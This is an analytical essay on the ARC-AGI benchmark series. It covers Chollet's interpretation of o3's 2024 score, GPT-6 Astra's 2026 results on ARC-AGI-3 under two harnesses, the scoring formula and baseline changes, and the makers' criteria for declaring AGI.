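The result also came sooner than Chollet had expected. In June, Patel had told him about friends who expected AGI within a couple of years and thought developers would add deliberate, step-by-step reasoning to language models relatively easily. Chollet replied that adding such reasoning was "the very hard and unobvious part", though he agreed that only experience would settle the question. By December, OpenAI had a model that apparently reasoned this way well enough to beat the average person on his benchmark.

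To explain the score, Chollet said that a language model stores millions of small programs, or procedures for transforming text, and that older models fetch one and apply it, which fails if none fits the task. He suggested that o3 combines stored programs into new ones by writing out possible series of steps in ordinary language, estimating how promising each one is and backtracking from dead ends. In June, he had told Patel that a search guided by a neural network was the way forward, so he could present o3 as support for his view that AGI needs new ideas.

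He overstated that support when he wrote that o3's improvement "proves that architecture is everything". In the same announcement, he admitted that he could only speculate about how the model works. We can't tell from the score alone how much of the gain came from a new architecture, a new way of training or practice on the puzzles.

He also thought o3 had two limitations that his preferred kind of program wouldn't have. A computer can test code by running it on the example grids, while o3 would have to rely on another model's judgement of its written steps. o3 also needed human examples of reasoning to learn to write and judge such steps, and couldn't learn this on its own as the game-playing program AlphaZero learned by playing itself. Both points depend on his guess about how o3 works.

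After o3, Chollet claimed less about what passing ARC-AGI shows. In 2019, he had expected a human-level solver to have nearly the scope of human cognition. On 6 January 2025, he wrote on Bluesky that version 1 was the most basic test of fluid intelligence possible. Passing it, he wrote, meant that a system had some fluid intelligence, but revealed "rather little" about how intelligent the system was or how close it was to a human.

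Chollet had doubts about version 1 before o3, so he may not have downgraded the test just because a machine had passed it. He told Patel in June that some of its tasks overlapped and that others might resemble material available online. Those doubts justify reading somewhat less into a high score, but it's less clear that they justify going from treating it as a sign of nearly human scope to treating it as barely any evidence of closeness to humans.

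### How others read the score

In *OpenAI's o3 model aced a test of AI reasoning*, Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, called the result "a very impressive leap in performance" but cautioned that outsiders knew too little about how OpenAI's models worked. Pfister and Jud, who attributed the score to trying a massive number of possible solutions, were less impressed, though they and Dietterich did not disagree about whether o3 was AGI.

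Some anonymous online commenters accused Chollet of backtracking. They argued that he should either accept o3 as AGI or admit he had been wrong to think the benchmark tested for it. The interview with Patel shows he hadn't changed his position on whether a solution would be AGI. But anyone who knew the benchmark only from its home page, which described it as a "formal benchmark of AGI", had good reason to think he had.

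Other commenters took his January post as good news about o3. They argued that if earlier models had no fluid intelligence, even a little was a major milestone, and the remaining question was how quickly it would grow. One became less enthusiastic after learning how many attempts and how much text o3 had needed for each puzzle.

### Why nobody won the Grand Prize

OpenAI didn't win the Grand Prize, which the organisers had raised from $500,000 to $600,000 in September. To win, a program had to score 85% on the private tasks, but o3 was tested on the semi-private ones. The program also had to run on the organisers' machines, without internet access and within a strict limit on computing power. That limit was about 12 hours on a single graphics processor for 100 tasks when the competition opened, or about seven minutes per task. The winners also had to publish their solution so that others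 could reproduce it. OpenAI kept o3 on its own computers and didn't publish how it worked. In the setting that came closest to the cost limits, o3 scored only 75.7%.

Mike Knoop had said in the June interview that if somebody beat the benchmark privately, the makers would hold the prize money until there was a public, reproducible version. He and Chollet wanted to encourage researchers to share their methods, because they thought secrecy at the large AI companies was slowing progress. After o3, ARC Prize repeated that the competition would run until someone produced an efficient, open-source solution that scored 85%.

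These conditions have nothing to do with whether a system is a general intelligence. A company could build an AGI and fail to qualify because it kept the system secret or spent too much on each puzzle, while a narrow program that reached 85% could win if it was public and cheap enough to run.

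## GPT-6 Astra and ARC-AGI-3 in September 2026

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, and ARC Prize published the model's results on ARC-AGI-3. Astra scored 62.7% on the semi-private games with the Standard harness, a minimal set-up that ARC Prize uses for every company's models. It scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which lets it use memory features that OpenAI built. When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March, no frontier model had scored above 1%. ARC Prize had no harder version ready for Astra, whereas soon after o3's high score on version 1 it had version 2, on which the released o3 scored about 3%.

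To beat ARC-AGI-3 by its makers' standard, a system must match human action efficiency across the private games the first time it sees them. Whether Astra did so depends partly on how ARC Prize calculates a score from the actions taken.

### How ARC Prize scores a game

For each level that a player finishes, ARC Prize compares the number of actions with a human baseline:

level score = (human baseline ÷ player's actions)²

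An unfinished level scores zero. ARC Prize averages the level scores in each game, weighting each level by its number, so level 3 counts three times as much as level 1. The final score is the unweighted average over all the games. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize squares the ratio because a player who needed twice as many actions as people do would otherwise still get half marks. It gives later levels more weight because a player can sometimes win the early ones by luck.

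Suppose a game has five levels, each with a human baseline of 10 actions. An AI finishes the first four in 10, 10, 20 and 10 actions and never finishes the fifth.

| Level | Weight | AI's actions | Level score | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 100% | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 100% | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 20 | 25% | 0.75 |
| 4 | 4 | 10 | 100% | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | not finished | 0% | 0 |

The AI gets 7.75 points out of a possible 15, so it scores 51.7% for the game. Most of the loss comes from the unfinished level. If the AI had finished it in ten actions, it would have scored 85%.

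A cap limits how much a player can gain by beating the baseline. In the March version of the paper, no level can score more than 100%, so a player who finds a two-action exploit on one level can't distort the average. The April version raises the limit to 115% in its text, but its formula caps the ratio at 1.15 and then squares it, which gives 132%. An AI that finished level 4 in eight actions would get 100%, 115% or 132%, depending on which rule applies. The April version also limits a game's score according to the levels completed, so extra credit on some levels can't make up for one the player never finished.

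Very different play can produce the same final score. A system would score 62.7% if it finished every level with about 26% more actions than the baseline. It would also score about 63% if it played 63% of the games perfectly and completed no levels in the rest.

### An easier human baseline

The makers also changed the human baseline. In the March version, the baseline for a level was the second-lowest action count among the ten or so people who tried the game. In April it became the upper median, which is the middle count, or the higher of the two middle counts if the number of players is even.

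Suppose six people finish a level in 10, 12, 15, 18, 22 and 30 actions. The March baseline would be 12 and the April baseline 18. An AI that took 18 actions would score 44% under the March rule and 100% under the April rule.

This probably explains why Opus 4.6's score doubled from 0.25% in the March version of the paper to 0.5% in the April version. Because of the squaring, a baseline about 41% higher is enough to double a score. The makers revised the rule more than four months before Astra's launch, so there is no reason to think they did it to help OpenAI. But matching human efficiency now means being as efficient as a typical person who finished the level, rather than one of the best two.

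### Astra's results

ARC Prize tested Astra at six effort settings, which control how much the model reasons before it replies. The table gives the scores on the semi-private games and the total cost of each run, to the nearest $100.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
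| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

The harness mattered much more than the effort setting. Astra scored higher with no reasoning effort on the Provider Adapter harness than it did at any effort setting on the Standard harness. More effort tended to make a run cheaper, presumably because a model that hasn't understood a game wastes a lot of actions and has to be prompted again for each one. On the Standard harness, the low-effort run scored half as much as the run with no effort, and ARC Prize doesn't explain why.

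ARC Prize reports that, in the max-effort run with the Provider Adapter harness, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. News reports often give these figures alongside the 99.9% score, which came from a different run.

By the makers' standard, Astra beat version 3 with the Provider Adapter harness and fell well short with the Standard harness. That standard covers all 110 private games, while ARC Prize tested Astra only on the 55 semi-private ones. A score of 99.9% on those games makes a very low score on the other 55 unlikely, but the paper doesn't say whether the two sets are equally hard.

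Astra was much less efficient on cost. Its two best runs cost about $475 per game with the Standard harness and $342 with the Provider Adapter harness, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game they attempted, before bonuses. ARC Prize also compares Astra's cost with that of the electricity needed to power a human brain, 0.067 cents per game. That comparison isn't fair, because Astra's price also covers things like chips and OpenAI's profit.

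The runs may also have broken a spending limit. TBPN Digest's *ARC Prize launches ARC AGI v3* (2026), which summarizes a launch-day interview with Knoop, mentions a cap of $10,000 per verification run. All twelve of Astra's runs cost more than that. It's unclear whether ARC Prize ever applied such a cap to this leaderboard, since the makers' paper already gave an expected cost of tens of thousands of dollars for a full run.

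### Comparing Astra with earlier models

The fair comparison with other models uses the Standard harness, on which OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored 7.8% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored 30.2%. The results table in OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, puts those scores next to Astra's 99.9%, with a footnote explaining that Astra ran on a different harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many outlets, including The Next Web, repeated the comparison without that caveat. The increase from Sol's 7.8% to Astra's 62.7% on the Standard harness is still very large. The comparison also lacks Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which had no published score on version 3, as Willison (2026) observed in *GPT‑6 Astra*.

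Shortly before the launch, OpenAI changed Astra's reported score from 98.6%, in its draft for journalists, to 99.9% in the published announcement. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy accused OpenAI more generally of what they call benchmaxxing, or rerunning tests under different conditions until the number improves. But in this case, OpenAI could have simply quoted a different row of ARC Prize's table, which lists 98.6% for Astra at max effort and 99.9% at high effort. Picking the best of six runs makes little difference here, as the average for the Provider Adapter harness is 98.3%.

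### What the Provider Adapter harness preserves

A commercial model normally has no memory of earlier requests beyond what the current request contains. In ARC-AGI-3, each request asks for the next action, and a game can take hundreds of actions. The Standard harness includes the model's visible reply in the next request, but not the hidden reasoning behind it. If Astra works out in its hidden reasoning that a certain key rotates an object, it has to write this down in the reply or work it out again later.

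The Provider Adapter harness changes two things. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, in a form that ARC Prize can't read. It also uses compaction, which condenses a long conversation so that it still fits within the amount of text the model can take in. OpenAI says these settings are closer to how people really use the model and don't specifically target ARC-AGI-3.

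Astra had less to work out again when its reasoning was preserved. ARC Prize compared the two harnesses on 167 combinations of game and effort setting that Astra solved with both. The Provider Adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and were about 3.7 times as fast. The comparison leaves out the games Astra could solve only with the Provider Adapter harness, where the extra memory presumably helped most.

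It isn't clear which of the two features made the difference, because ARC Prize's post doesn't include runs with only one of them switched on. In the runs with no reasoning effort, the Provider Adapter harness still raised Astra's score from 35.2% to 96.7%. If Astra did no hidden reasoning in those runs, there was none to preserve, which would suggest that much of the improvement came from keeping a fuller record of the game.

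The Next Web's headline goes too far in attributing the 99.9% to the harness rather than the model, because neither feature contains any knowledge of the games, and a memory can't solve a puzzle by itself. More likely, Astra could already work out unfamiliar games but often lost track of what it had learned. Something similar may be true of other models. The same article reports that Nvidia built a harness with which Claude Opus 5 went from 30.2% to clearing every level, though it doesn't say whether those were hidden games or how closely Nvidia had tailored the harness to them.

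Commentators also disagree about whether the Provider Adapter harness gives OpenAI an unfair advantage. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* describes it as proprietary and inaccessible to rival developers, while The Next Web says it uses documented features that any developer can call. Both could be partly right, because anyone who pays for Astra can switch these features on, but they don't work with other companies' models. The September post gives no Provider Adapter scores for other models, so it doesn't show how far ahead Astra would be if every model used its own memory features.

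The Standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies, but the Provider Adapter harness is probably fairer for comparing Astra with people. ARC Prize's human testers had no notepad, but they could remember what they had been thinking. Astra couldn't do this with the Standard harness, which gave it a notepad instead.

### A policy of no harness, then of two

In March, the makers' policy was to allow no harness for official scores. *ARC-AGI-3* argued that a future AGI wouldn't need "task-specific external handholding" to approach a new task. A harness built for these games can contain a lot of its designers' intelligence, and can raise a model's score without making the model better at anything else. The makers set up a separate community leaderboard for such systems, where developers report their own scores, and warned people not to treat those scores as evidence of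 progress towards AGI.

In September, ARC Prize announced that its leaderboard would show clearly labeled results for both harnesses from then on. It explained that the Standard harness compares models under the same minimal conditions, while the Provider Adapter harness measures how well a model does with the features its own developer designed for it.

The new policy contradicts the wording of the old one but not the reasons behind it. The makers had objected to harnesses built for ARC-AGI-3, whereas preserving a model's reasoning is useful for almost any long task. The March paper had predicted that the best general ideas from harness research would end up inside the companies' own products. The Standard harness is also not really new, because the March prompt already told models that their entire reply would be carried to the next turn. The foundation seems to have named what it used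 to call no harness.

The timing is harder to defend. In its launch-day post on X, ARC Prize called the Provider Adapter harness new (the post is reproduced in Marcus, 2026, *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*). So the foundation announced the second kind of official score on the same day as the first result to benefit from it. It would have been better to publish the rule before anyone had seen a score. But ARC Prize gave both results in the first line of its summary, and anyone who prefers the March policy can use the 62.7% score.

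### How Astra played

ARC Prize's analysts thought Astra's notes stood out for their precision. As it played, the model invented a compact shorthand to record where the objects were, what each control did, and what it planned to do next. In the game s5i5, for example, it wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2", an ordered list of changes to two coloured mechanisms. In wa30, it noted the turn number and the player's coordinates and direction.

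These notes are evidence that Astra had identified the parts of the game and how they worked, and wasn't winning by blind search. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models, has argued for years that AI needs explicit models of the world like these. He found it "extraordinarily vindicating" that Astra builds them. But he also wrote that the key question is how robust this ability is, and that nobody outside OpenAI knows.

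ARC Prize also tried Astra with PRO-LONG, a harness that let it write and run its own code. In tu93, a maze with guards and moving patrols, Astra first wrote a program to navigate the maze, then added programs to fight, to predict the patrols, and to check those predictions against what it saw. ARC Prize treats this as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because the human testers couldn't run code.

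According to the ARC Prize post, the makers expected before the launch that action efficiency would continue to separate humans from AI, and that even a model that solved a game would probably need to explore much more than a person. This turned out to be true only of brute-force methods. Frontier models tend either to fail to understand a game or to understand it and play about as efficiently as people do.

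The squared ratio therefore probably affected the scores less than its designers intended. If a model that understands a game usually plays it efficiently, a score of 62.7% mostly reflects how many levels the model finished, rather than how many actions it wasted.

Astra's efficiency may also partly reflect the human testers' incentives. ARC Prize paid them $5 for each game they completed, however many actions they used, and gave them 90 minutes for about nine games. They had more reason to be quick than to save actions, and pressing a key to see what happens is often quicker than thinking it through. Thinking for longer doesn't lower a model's score, because reasoning doesn't count as an action. So the 51.7% shows that Astra needed less experience of a game than people used, but people might have managed with less if they had been trying to save actions.

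The other gap in the evidence is Astra's training. ARC Prize's September post doesn't discuss whether OpenAI had trained the model on similar games, and OpenAI's assurance that it didn't target ARC-AGI-3 covers only the two harness settings. This also makes it hard to tell whether the result supports Donkers's expectation that only a completely new paradigm would saturate version 3. Marcus complained that we know little about how Astra works, so outsiders can't tell whether it is a new paradigm or a better-trained version of the old one.

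### The makers' verdict

ARC Prize's post says that a future AGI should be able to solve version 3 with the Standard harness. Astra scored only 62.7% with that harness, so the benchmark's makers could have used the kind of argument they had relied on for years and said that Astra isn't a general intelligence because it fails something every general intelligence could do. Instead, they wrote that version 3 required AI to build models of unfamiliar environments efficiently and to achieve goals without specific instructions, and that Astra "clears this bar". They still declined to call it AGI, saying that saturating the benchmark isn't proof of AGI.

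There were good reasons not to use the stronger argument. The requirement is based on humans being able to solve the games, but the people in ARC Prize's tests could remember their own reasoning. The makers haven't shown that people could match the baseline if they forgot everything between actions except what they had written down. Some probably could, by taking very careful notes. Until somebody tests this, the claim that an AGI should be able to do it is only a plausible opinion.

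It's also unclear whether 62.7% is a failing score by human standards. Testers completed only 42% of their plays of the public games, and the hidden games are harder, so an average person may well score below 62.7% on those. With the Standard harness, Astra falls short of the makers' baseline, but that baseline describes only people who finished the level.

So the makers were probably right not to say that Astra had failed. But then their claim about the Standard harness makes more sense as a prediction that the first AGI will also be good at keeping notes. It can't be a strict requirement, because then Astra would have failed it and there would have been no need to discuss whether a pass is proof.

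Their verdict was also weaker than the one on o3. In December 2024, Chollet wrote that he didn't think o3 was AGI and pointed to easy tasks it couldn't do. In September 2026, the foundation wrote only that it was "not claiming" that Astra is AGI, and Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". Neither statement rules out that Astra is AGI, and the post doesn't list any simple problems that people can solve but Astra can't.

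It instead describes the benchmark's limits. The games are narrow in scope and format, each has a fixed goal, and their mechanics are deterministic, so the same action in the same situation always has the same result. The real world is more complex and open-ended. These limits are the right kind of reason for saying that a pass isn't sufficient, because they explain how a system could do well on the games and badly elsewhere, but they don't show whether Astra is such a system. The makers also knew about them when they designed the benchmark.

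### What the makers said at the launch

According to the September post, the makers "made it clear" when they launched version 3 that saturating it wouldn't be "proof of achieving AGI". The quotation marks suggest that the phrase comes from something published at the time. But it doesn't appear in the March or April version of the technical paper, and ARC Prize's launch post, *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026), contains neither the phrase nor any similar warning. Someone may have said it at the launch event in San Francisco, where Chollet and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed how to measure intelligence.

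The makers of ARC-AGI didn't wait for Astra's result to deny that solving the benchmark would be enough to show general intelligence. ARC Prize had said much the same about version 1 after o3's score, and Donkers, a game developer, had said it about version 3 in an interview in the spring of 2026. But that interview fell well short of making the point clear at the launch.

Some of the launch material gave a different impression. The technical paper said that the official leaderboard was meant to help the public sense "how close frontier models are to human-level general intelligence". By that description, a score of 99.9% would mean that Astra is very close. Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* attributed the promise in its headline to the foundation. A warning can be useful even if it is sometimes a false alarm, but readers who learned about the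 benchmark from that article could reasonably have expected a more definite answer when the score reached 99.9%.

### OpenAI's claims

OpenAI claims in its announcement that Astra "saturates" ARC-AGI-3. This is fair for the result with the Provider Adapter harness, but the announcement omits the 62.7%. OpenAI also quotes Kamradt as saying that Astra had effectively reached "human parity on the benchmark" and was the best model his foundation had ever tested. The quotation omits which harness produced the result and that the foundation wasn't calling Astra AGI.

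Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* notes that OpenAI didn't formally claim in the announcement that Astra is AGI either. The company's president, Greg Brockman, made bolder claims at a press conference on launch day. He predicted that people looking back in a couple of years would date the creation of AGI to about this time, and added, "I think it might be about this model". *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* (Bauschard, 2026) reports that he said it was not unreasonable to believe that we are now in the AGI era, and that he ended with "Welcome to the AGI era".

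Headlines repeated that line without the hedges. Brockman was guessing how people will later describe this period, and he didn't say that Astra had met a definition of AGI. Bauschard compares this with the first smartphone, which started an era without having all the features of later ones. Nothing measured in 2026 could refute such a claim, which is its weakness.

OpenAI's Charter, as quoted by Business Standard, defines AGI differently, as a system that works largely on its own and outperforms people at most economically valuable work. A score on unfamiliar puzzle games isn't direct evidence of that, and OpenAI's other results for Astra are less impressive. Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can complete multi-step business tasks across several programs, and 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a set of realistic office tasks. By OpenAI's definition, the evidence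 that Astra is AGI is weaker than the evidence from ARC-AGI-3 that it learns unfamiliar games as efficiently as people do.

### Whether Astra improved as much elsewhere

If ARC-AGI-3 measures a general ability to learn, a model that improves enormously on it should also improve on other tasks. According to OpenAI, AutomationBench scores rose from 18.1% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 41.4% with Astra, and Terminal-Bench Science scores rose from 22.4% to 64.6%. On DeepSWE, a programming test, the score rose only from 72.7% to 74.1%.

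The company Artificial Analysis found less improvement. Its Intelligence Index combines results from many tests. On the version in use at launch, Astra scored 61.2 and Sol 60.9. The Next Web reports that Astra did better than Sol on long knowledge-work tasks and gave fewer false answers to factual questions, but did worse on customer support for banks, scientific programming and a test based on economically valuable tasks. Artificial Analysis has since rebuilt the index with harder tasks.

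Such comparisons can't show how general Astra is, because the tests differ in difficulty and in how much room they leave for improvement. But an eightfold increase on version 3 with almost no change in a broad average suggests that the games measure something narrower than general intelligence, or something that most other tests don't need. Marcus expects Astra to have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks and to do best where answers can be reliably checked. The version 3 games meet that condition, because a player always finds out when it has completed a level. He also wrote that success on the benchmark isn't proof of AGI, "despite the name of the task".

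### Chollet brings his forecast forward

Chollet treated the result as important evidence. He said progress had been twice as fast as he had predicted, and he now expects AGI sooner, according to Pixel Magazine's Portuguese news article *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026).

Chollet's change of forecast fits what he said when ARC-AGI-3 came out. Semafor reports that he told Fast Company at the time that any rapid improvement in scores would represent real progress towards AGI. The best score on the Standard harness then rose from under 1% to 62.7% in less than six months. His reaction is what one would expect from someone who thinks a pass is strong evidence of progress but not proof of AGI.

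A later model could make the dispute about harnesses irrelevant by solving the games with only its own notes. OpenAI's next candidate, GPT-6.1 Astra, won't do so soon, because the company has abandoned the model's planned rollout over safety concerns, according to Live Science.

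## Replacing each solved version with a harder one

ARC Prize follows each solved benchmark with a harder one. Version 2 came out three months after o3's high score on version 1. ARC Prize wrote in its post on Astra's results that it was exploring what the next generation should test. A sceptic could reasonably ask whether any result would lead the makers to say that AGI has arrived.

In ARC Prize's December 2024 announcement, Chollet explained why he didn't think o3 was AGI, then wrote that AGI will have arrived once nobody can come up with tasks that are "easy for regular humans but hard for AI".

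### The makers' stopping rule

Under this rule, a system is an AGI if no task is easy for ordinary people but hard for the system. This is meant as a sufficient condition for AGI, whereas passing any one version is not sufficient. The makers also treat the condition as necessary. The Decoder quotes them as writing in their preview of version 3, "As long as that gap remains, we do not have AGI".

Each version of ARC-AGI is then a sample of tasks from the gap. By this rule, a system must solve them to be an AGI, but one that does may still fail other tasks from the gap. So the makers can say without contradiction that solving version 3 is necessary but not sufficient, and that they'll now look for harder tasks.

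The designers look for tasks that current AI does badly on, so the sample isn't random. If a model could do 99% of all the tasks that people find easy, designers could still fill a benchmark with tasks from the other 1%, and the model would score close to zero. When version 2 came out, eWeek reported scores of 1% for OpenAI's o1-pro and 0.0% for o3-mini-high. Such scores show that the models failed at some tasks people find easy, but we can infer very little from them about how common those tasks were.

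The rule also doesn't quite match the makers' definition of AGI, which covers any skill a human can acquire, including skills that take years. A system might do everything that people find easy and still need far more practice than a medical student to learn surgery. That system would be an AGI under the rule but not under the definition. The makers could reply that surgery consists of many small steps, most of them easy for people, so a system that struggled to learn it would also struggle with some easy task. That's plausible, but nobody has shown it. Kamradt's version of the rule is closer to the definition because it refers to problems that humans *can* do rather than ones they find easy.

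### The charge of moving the goalposts

After o3, anonymous commenters accused Chollet of something like moving the goalposts, which means changing a standard after somebody has met it. The complaint is much older than ARC-AGI. In her 1979 history of AI, *Machines Who Think*, Pamela McCorduck wrote that whenever a computer did something that had seemed to need intelligence, critics said it wasn't really thinking. This pattern is known as the AI effect. The computer scientist Larry Tesler summed it up by saying that intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet. Chess is the usual example, because many people regarded it as a mark of intelligence until IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, and then decided that good chess needs only a fast search.

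*ARC-AGI-3* says that the series measures the "residual gap" between current AI and human-level AGI, and that this gap is "definitionally a moving target". This wording makes the benchmark's creators look guilty of changing the standard whenever a system meets it, because if the gap existed by definition, no system could ever close it.

A more charitable reading is that the gap between AI and humans changes only because AI improves. The moving target would then be what the next benchmark should test, while the standard for AGI stays at human level. This fits a foreword that ARC Prize (2025) published that January, in which Knoop and Chollet said that future versions would focus on shrinking the gap "towards zero".

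The dates also support the makers' case. They had been working on version 2 since 2022 and had already started on version 3 when they published o3's results, so they didn't invent either in response to a high score. Chollet published his stopping rule three months before version 2 was released and fifteen months before version 3, well before any system solved either. But he published it in the same post as o3's score, so it can't show that the makers had settled on their standard before version 1 was solved. Chollet's interview with Patel six months earlier is better evidence of that.

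Nicky Case and Nora Danger, who built a program for the grid puzzles, think the complaint rests on a misunderstanding. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026), they write that the benchmark was designed to detect the bare minimum of fluid general intelligence, and they compare version 1 to MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits that beginners in machine vision practise on. This fairly describes Chollet's position after o3, but it fits less well with the 2024 launch, when the makers advertised the same puzzles as the only test of general intelligence.

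### Whether the human standard stayed fixed

The makers' best defence is that people were the standard all along, which is broadly true, but "people" has meant different things. Chollet's rule refers to "regular humans", his forecast for version 2 referred to a smart human, and Kamradt has spoken of a capable one. *ARC-AGI-3* describes its bar as "easy for humans", although two successes among ten testers were enough to meet it. Most testers failed to finish some of the public games, so finishing those games isn't easy for regular humans. A system that failed only on those games would not have failed by Chollet's rule.

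The makers have also changed how they calculate the standard. A few weeks after version 3 came out, they lowered the human baseline, which made the benchmark easier for AI, the opposite of what the critics allege. They made the remaining prize on version 2 easier to win as well. For years the Grand Prize required a score of 85%, but ARC Prize (2026) announced that this year it will go to the best open-source solution regardless of score. The makers had a practical reason, since 2026 is the last year of that competition. Neither change is evidence of bad faith, but both show that the makers have a lot of discretion over the standard.

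### No deadline and no referee

A more serious problem with the stopping rule is that nobody could tell when it had been satisfied. Under the rule, AGI has arrived when creating a certain type of task becomes impossible. One such task is enough to show that AGI hasn't arrived, but no number of failed attempts shows that such a task can't exist. Chollet didn't specify how many attempts must fail, how long people should keep trying, or who should decide.

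The rule also depends on the designers' ingenuity, since they might fail to think of new tasks even when suitable ones exist. The studio that made version 3 already found it harder to think of new games than to program them. If it failed to produce a version 4, the reason might be that Astra's successors can do everything people find easy, or only that a dozen game developers had run out of ideas.

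The rule could also lead to the opposite mistake. Clever designers might always find some minor task that people do without thinking and machines get wrong, perhaps because of a quirk in how the machines process images. Machines would then never qualify as AGI under the rule, even if they could learn every trade and science as fast as people. If such a quirk shouldn't matter, the rule needs a threshold for how important or how common the remaining tasks must be to count against AGI.

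It's also unclear who should judge whether AGI has arrived. According to TBPN Digest's machine-made summary of Knoop's interview, the field can declare AGI when ARC runs out of gaps to test. That would make the foundation the judge, and it has a reason to keep finding gaps because its competitions and public role depend on them. The foundation has reported results that went against its expectations, including Astra's, so it would be unfair to treat this incentive as proof of bias, but it is a reason to want someone else involved. Meanwhile, Semafor reported that the physicist who invented the term AGI and the chief executive of Nvidia had both recently said that it was already here, at a time when the top models scored below 1% on version 3.

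### How to make the rule testable

The rule would be testable if the makers turned it into a time-limited search for tasks that are easy for people but that the AI system fails. They would have to define "easy" beforehand, for example as eight out of ten randomly recruited adults solving the task at the first attempt. They would also have to choose the AI system and the harness, and decide how many designers to use and how many months to give them. The designers should include people from outside the foundation, ideally some who expect to succeed and are paid for each task the system fails.

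Suppose they produced 300 such tasks, independently of one another, and the system solved them all. If its true failure rate on tasks by designers like these were 1%, the chance of no failures in 300 would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So one could be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the limit is roughly three divided by the number of tries. Version 3 has only 55 semi-private games, so even a perfect score on them would be compatible with a failure rate of about 5% on similar games.

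The designers could not know in advance which tasks the system would fail, and they would have to submit every task they made that people found easy. If they tested tasks on the system first and kept only the ones it failed, they would only find out whether there is a gap at all, which is what the foundation does now.

Zero failures still wouldn't prove that no such task exists, but the makers would have to either accept that the system had met their condition or explain what was wrong with a procedure they had agreed to. They don't face that choice now. When Knoop cited a lack of evidence for calling Astra AGI, he didn't say what evidence would be enough.

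### How long each version lasted

Successive versions have needed replacing sooner and sooner. The table gives the time from each version's release to a high score by a commercial model.

| Version | Released | High score | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2019 | 87.5%, o3, December 2024 | about five years |
| 2 | March 2025 | over 90%, GPT-5.6 Sol, mid-2026 | about 16 months |
| 3 | March 2026 | 62.7% (Standard) or 99.9% (Provider Adapter), Astra, September 2026 | under six months |

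In mid-2026, Alberto noted in the newsletter article *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had scored 0.43% on version 3 and that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8% about three months later. He wrote that if the trend continued, the benchmark would be saturated by the end of the year. With the Provider Adapter harness, it was saturated at the beginning of September.

It is tempting to extend the lifetimes in the same way, but they aren't measured consistently enough for that. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* notes that scores on version 3 can't be compared with those on the grid versions, because they also depend on action efficiency. The choice of dates matters as well:

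- Version 1 spent most of its five years in obscurity. Knoop and Chollet themselves called it "relatively obscure" before the 2024 competition. From the announcement of that competition to o3's score was only about six months.
- Version 2 took 16 months to reach 90%, but Gemini 3 Deep Think had 84.6% after eleven.
- The makers released three games from version 3 as a preview in July 2025. Counting from then, version 3 lasted more than thirteen months.

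All three versions lasted between six and sixteen months, measured from when large companies had reason to care about them. There is no obvious trend, and three data points could hardly establish one. If each version lasted a third as long as the one before, all future versions combined would last less than three months, however many the makers built.

The table also shows only how long each version lasted against expensive commercial models. In 2026 Case and Danger reached 31.53% on the competition's leaderboard by combining the winning entry from 2025, which had scored 24% on version 2, with their own program. Their program uses no neural networks and costs a tiny fraction of a cent per task. No program that is both cheap and public has come close to 85%.

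The shortening shows that a very low score at launch is a poor guide to scores over the following year. Commercial models started near zero on both version 2 and version 3, and a reader who concluded from those scores that AI was many years from solving the tasks would have been wrong both times. The shortening doesn't show that AGI is close or that version 3 was easy. GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly solved both grid versions when it scored 7.8% on the games, which suggests that the games required something the grids didn't.

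The makers also now take longer to build a version than developers take to solve it. They worked on version 2 for more than two years and on version 3 for at least fifteen months. If the next version takes as long, there will be long periods with no unsolved version. This matters for the stopping rule because nobody outside the foundation can then tell whether a gap has disappeared or the designers just haven't turned it into a benchmark yet.

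### Plans for a fourth version

One of these periods may have begun in September 2026, at least for people who accept the result with the Provider Adapter harness. According to TBPN Digest, Knoop said in March that the foundation had already started work on version 4 and planned a version 5, with a new release in each of the next two years if progress in AI called for it. Versions 2 and 3 both came out in late March, so an annual schedule would put version 4 in the spring of 2027.

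Little else about ARC-AGI-4 is public. Case and Danger wrote in 2026 that it had no official release material, but they expected it to be about open-ended innovation and sketched how their program might be extended to it. In September, ARC Prize said it was "actively exploring" the questions that should shape the next benchmarks, which sounds like an earlier stage than Knoop's remark in March suggested. The speakers listed for ARC Prize's research summit in Boston on 23 October 2026 include a co-inventor of novelty search, a method that rewards programs for doing something new rather than for getting closer to a goal. The summit's web page doesn't mention a version 4.

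ARC Prize names two candidates for what to test next. *Recursive self-improvement* means an AI system builds a better one, which then builds a better one still. *Open-ended innovation* means coming up with new and worthwhile things without being given a goal. Both address limits the foundation admits in version 3, where every game has a fixed goal and fully predictable rules.

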